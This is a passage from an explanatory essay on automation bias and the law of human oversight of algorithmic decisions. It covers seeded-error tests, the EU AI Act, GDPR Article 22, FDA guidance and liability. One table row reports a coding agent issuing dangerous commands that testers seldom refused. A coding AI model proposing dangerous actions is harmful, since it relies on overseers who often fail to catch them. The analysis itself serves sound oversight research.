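Seeded errors can also be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 security officers to rate 600 of the airport's test images. After adjusting for the mix of images, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay where no attacker would hide it. The share of unrealistic images was 65% when the weapon was among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag.

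Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the test probably overestimates how many real threats officers would catch. They still consider it useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on it also do better on a separate certification test. The overestimate could be large. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, whereas the officers at the European airport missed 12% of the inserted images. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap does not measure how much easier the inserted images are to detect.

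The insurer's own past mistakes, such as the flood claim, are probably its best source of realistic tests. But it knows only about the mistakes that somebody eventually found, and the others may be harder to catch.

People may also work differently because they know about the test. Becker and colleagues cite research in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall, though rare targets remained harder to find. Officers who know about seeded claims may read every file more carefully, which benefits customers for as long as it lasts. They may also learn to recognise the fakes. An airport officer who looks for odd-looking images instead of weapons could score very well and still miss a real bomb. An insurer that seeds claims should therefore check whether its officers can tell the seeded claims from ordinary ones.

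It can also audit real decisions. A second officer would take a random sample of claims and decide each from the original documents, without seeing the score or the first officer's decision. This avoids artificial errors, but it is slow when the system is accurate. If the system is wrong on 5% of claims, the second officer has to examine about 1,200 to find 60 wrong outputs. At ten minutes a file, that takes 200 hours. If the system is wrong on one claim in 1,000, finding 60 takes 10,000 hours.

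A smaller audit can still help the insurer interpret its seeded tests. If officers catch 90% of seeded errors but only eight of the 20 wrong outputs that an audit finds, the seeded errors are probably too easy, and the 90% is not good evidence that officers catch most real errors.

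## What does the law ask of human oversight, and can people meet it?

Suppose the insurer's audit finds that its officers miss 12 of 20 wrong outputs. Whether the company is breaking the law depends on where it operates and what it uses the system for. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. Under data protection law, a person's involvement in a decision can mean that the rules on solely automated decisions don't apply.

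### The duty to make oversight possible

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 mainly addresses the provider. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

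The provider must also enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. Earlier experiments and accidents suggest how hard each may be:

| What the overseer must be able to do | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions | Only 18 of 48 doctors and medical students said they had noticed an AI's decline from 90% accuracy to zero |
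| Remain aware of the tendency to rely automatically or too much on its output | Teaching Skitka's students about this reduced commission errors by a third, but not omission errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Highlighting a model's uncertain words made readers agree with it slightly more |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Professional testers refused only 13.6% of a coding agent's dangerous commands |
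| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A Patriot officer may not have known that readying the launchers would fire them |

None of this evidence shows that a provider has broken the law, because Article 14 does not guarantee that overseers will succeed. An overseer could miss an error even if the provider supplied a clear display and a working stop button.

The second row shows where the Act expressly mentions automation bias. The wording covers both the habit that Mosier and Skitka defined and the over-reliance that can result from it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act names, and they found little in the legislative history to explain the choice.

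Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because a second official who works alongside the first may add little, as with Skitka's pairs of students. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate there, although a false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

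### Which systems, and from when

These duties do not apply yet. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

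A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private company could therefore keep an old system with a poor interface indefinitely. It might hesitate to improve the interface if regulators would count the improvement as a significant change.

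The insurer's fraud score would probably not be high-risk, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not claims for burst pipes. Annex III would cover a system that helps a public authority decide who gets a benefit, as the Dutch model did.

A company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect a system's classification because it does not change the system's purpose. The provider of a high-risk system has oversight obligations no matter who makes the final decision.

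### Awareness, and who controls the causes

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that those with the duty do not control all the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload and chooses and trains the staff. If the insurer gives an officer ninety seconds per claim, the software provider can do little about it.

The Act does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). That list resembles the conditions an overseer needs to correct an error, although it leaves out time, unless time counts as support. It also doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should still have to make overseers aware of the bias, as far as deployers control its causes, but no court has yet confirmed this interpretation.

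They also expect some providers to read the duty as requiring only notification, and to put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. They reject this reading because the article requires *effective* oversight, and nobody can know whether a measure works without checking its results. The experiments support their concern, since students given Skitka's most successful instructions still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

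A stronger duty could have the opposite fault. If providers fear blame only when people follow bad advice, they have a reason to fill the screen with caveats and encourage overseers to reject outputs. The deployer and the people it decides about would then lose out when overseers rejected good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted some additional human error so that humans would keep making the decisions. That choice might be defensible for an asylum claim, where people may value a human decision for its own sake. It is harder to defend for a medical scan, since most patients would presumably prefer the correct diagnosis.

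### Proving it afterwards

A regulator that wanted to fine a provider would have to show what went wrong. Awareness is a state of mind, and it is rarely possible to tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier think re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually be too expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information overseers received and look for signs of inattention in the timing of their decisions.

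Decision times would be weak evidence by themselves. A four-second decision may have been an easy one, and Manzey's students sometimes opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis. A court would learn more from the results of tests with deliberately planted errors. Regulators could ask deployers to keep these results, though a company might then have a reason to plant errors that are easy to catch.

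Sometimes nobody agrees on which decisions were errors. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test, but an overseer may still judge it fair. With so few applicants, selecting one more woman would have closed the gap. The overseer also has to apply EU discrimination law, in which judges have relied less on fixed percentages and more on context. If she approves the list, an expert cannot say whether she over-relied on the system until someone has settled whether the list was unfair.

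### When a person's involvement takes a decision outside the rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the insurer now. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

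An automated decision still falls under Article 22 if an officer only presses "confirm". In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a credit score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out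 or end a contract.

The court was concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency could have refused to explain it by saying it had made no decision. If the insurer bought its fraud scores from another company and refused nearly every claim with a high score, that company might be making automated decisions too.

The judgment leaves open how strongly a decision must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. An officer who agrees with the score on 97% of claims may be following it blindly or reading every file. The difference matters a great deal under Article 22, but the agreement rate does not show it. It is also unclear whether referring a claim for investigation affects a customer significantly enough to count, though refusing to pay for her kitchen very probably does.

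Automation bias therefore creates a problem for data protection law. If a court accepts an officer's habitual agreement with the system as human involvement, the customer gets neither an independent judgement nor the safeguards for automated decisions. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that the distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls.

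Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. That should make it harder for an organisation to rely on a token reviewer. But the Act also widens the range of significant decisions that organisations can fully automate, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British insurer may therefore find it easier to admit that software decides and offer a proper appeal than to show that a ninety-second human review is meaningful.

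### A doctor who can review the basis

American law on medical software has a similar boundary. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on those recommendations.

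The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support gave automation bias as one reason for this boundary. The agency considered people more likely to over-rely on software when it gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when the situation is urgent and they have little time to consider other information. It therefore treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. In a January 2026 revision, the agency relaxed its position on single answers. It said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against some software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

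The time limit is sensible, because an explanation does not help a doctor who has no time to check. But the statute concerns whether a doctor *can* review the basis for the advice, and much of the research on automation bias concerns people who could have checked and did not. Even a doctor who reads the stated basis may not learn what it omits. The condition works best as a minimum, since a doctor can only trust or ignore advice that nobody can review.

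### Who takes the blame?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against relying on such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies can do harm. A government that wants to use a questionable algorithm can point to the official who reviews its output, and the public may then accept a system it would otherwise have rejected. If something goes wrong, attention turns to the official instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

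The evidence for the first part of the argument, about human performance, is mixed. Skitka's students caught nearly half of the aid's failures, so "unable" is too strong as a general description. The second part depends less on exact error rates. A reviewer who catches half of a system's errors is useful, but her review does not justify a system that should not exist, such as one that raises people's risk scores because of their nationality.

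The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator who takes the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over the technology. The operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Three Mile Island is one of her examples. Operators can still deserve some of the blame, as when an officer has the file, the skill, the authority and plenty of time to review a decision but plays cards instead.

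Doctors may already feel this pressure. In *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) describe a psychiatrist whose hospital has introduced a tool for predicting suicide. She may feel legally exposed if she departs from its assessment without recording why, and just as exposed if she follows it and the patient dies. Madeira and colleagues argue that responsibility stays with the clinician while practical authority moves to the system. They acknowledge that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited. Most of the 254 Italian psychiatrists in a survey they cite reported practising defensively because of legal pressure, but the survey did not concern AI.

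The AI Act does not settle who pays compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue for negligence involving AI, then listed it for withdrawal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised directive on product liability covers defective software, but a patient harmed because a hospital used a sound product badly depends on national negligence law.

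Madeira and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to who controlled each cause and could have prevented the harm. In the flood case, the software's developer would be responsible for swapping the day and month in 03/05. The insurer would be responsible for leaving the invoice off the screen and setting a quota that allowed no time to look for it. The officer would be responsible only for what she could reasonably have done in ninety seconds. The proposal is not existing law, and it would require courts to reconstruct what each party knew. But it matches blame to control much better than a rule that holds whoever pressed the button responsible.

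### Reasons to keep a person

A person can still do things that a fraud score cannot. The officer can ring the customer, learn that the flood was in May and notice that the form-reading program has a fault. She can recognise a situation the system's designers never considered. Someone who has lost money can also ask her for reasons, and a manager can require her to give them.

Human review may work better after a decision than before it. Suppose the insurer refuses 100 claims in every 1,000, 20 of them wrongly. If 15 of the wrongly refused customers appeal, along with 10 of the 80 rightly refused, 60% of appeals should succeed, whereas only 2% of the claims in the original queue were wrong refusals. The person who hears the appeals no longer has to search for rare errors, and the customer has a strong incentive to send her the plumber's invoice.

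Appeals correct only some errors. Five of the wrongly refused customers in this example never appeal, perhaps because they are ill or assume the computer is right. Nobody appeals when the insurer pays a fraudulent claim. An appeal also helps little if the reviewer cannot trace the disputed figure, as the Horizon cases showed, or if the harm cannot be undone.

Human discretion can add unfairness as well as remove it. Lumbroso cites a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges could depart from a risk score's recommendation, and how they used this discretion differed by race among defendants with identical scores. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form others could assess, so researchers could see the pattern only by analysing many cases together.

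Lumbroso therefore proposes that whoever makes a consequential decision should also record the condition that would have reversed it. The officer might write, "Refer, because the flood was four days after cover began. I would pay if it had happened later." Anyone who found the invoice would then know that the decision had to change. An officer who never looked at the file could write the same thing, so the record does not prove that she checked. But it gives an appeal reviewer a specific condition to test, unlike a record that says only "approved after human review".

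### Evidence before deployment

Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only if it was approved. An agency could no longer satisfy the rules just by appointing a reviewer.

Spatola makes a similar case to policymakers in the United States, where several states are introducing requirements for human review and impact assessments. He wants agencies to test whether officials can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and to keep monitoring them once it is in use. He reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on direct answers from an AI became worse at noticing obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, but the recommendation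 does not depend on his result alone, because a test given when an official first uses a system would miss any decline in attention that takes months to develop.

The main objection is that such a requirement could keep a worse process in place. Staff may make many mistakes without a system, and nobody asks the agency to prove that they don't. If officials get 80% of cases right on their own and 94% with a system, a rule that forbids the system because they catch only a third of its errors will harm the people it is meant to protect. The evidence should therefore include how well the agency decides now and who suffers from each kind of mistake.

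A system may still be usable after a failed test. If the insurer's officers cannot reliably spot wrongly high scores, the insurer could let the software approve payments but not recommend refusals. An officer would then decide the remaining claims from the documents, without seeing a score. The insurer would lose money on some fraudulent claims that the software approved, but an officer would no longer refuse an honest customer because the software had misread a date and given the claim a high score.
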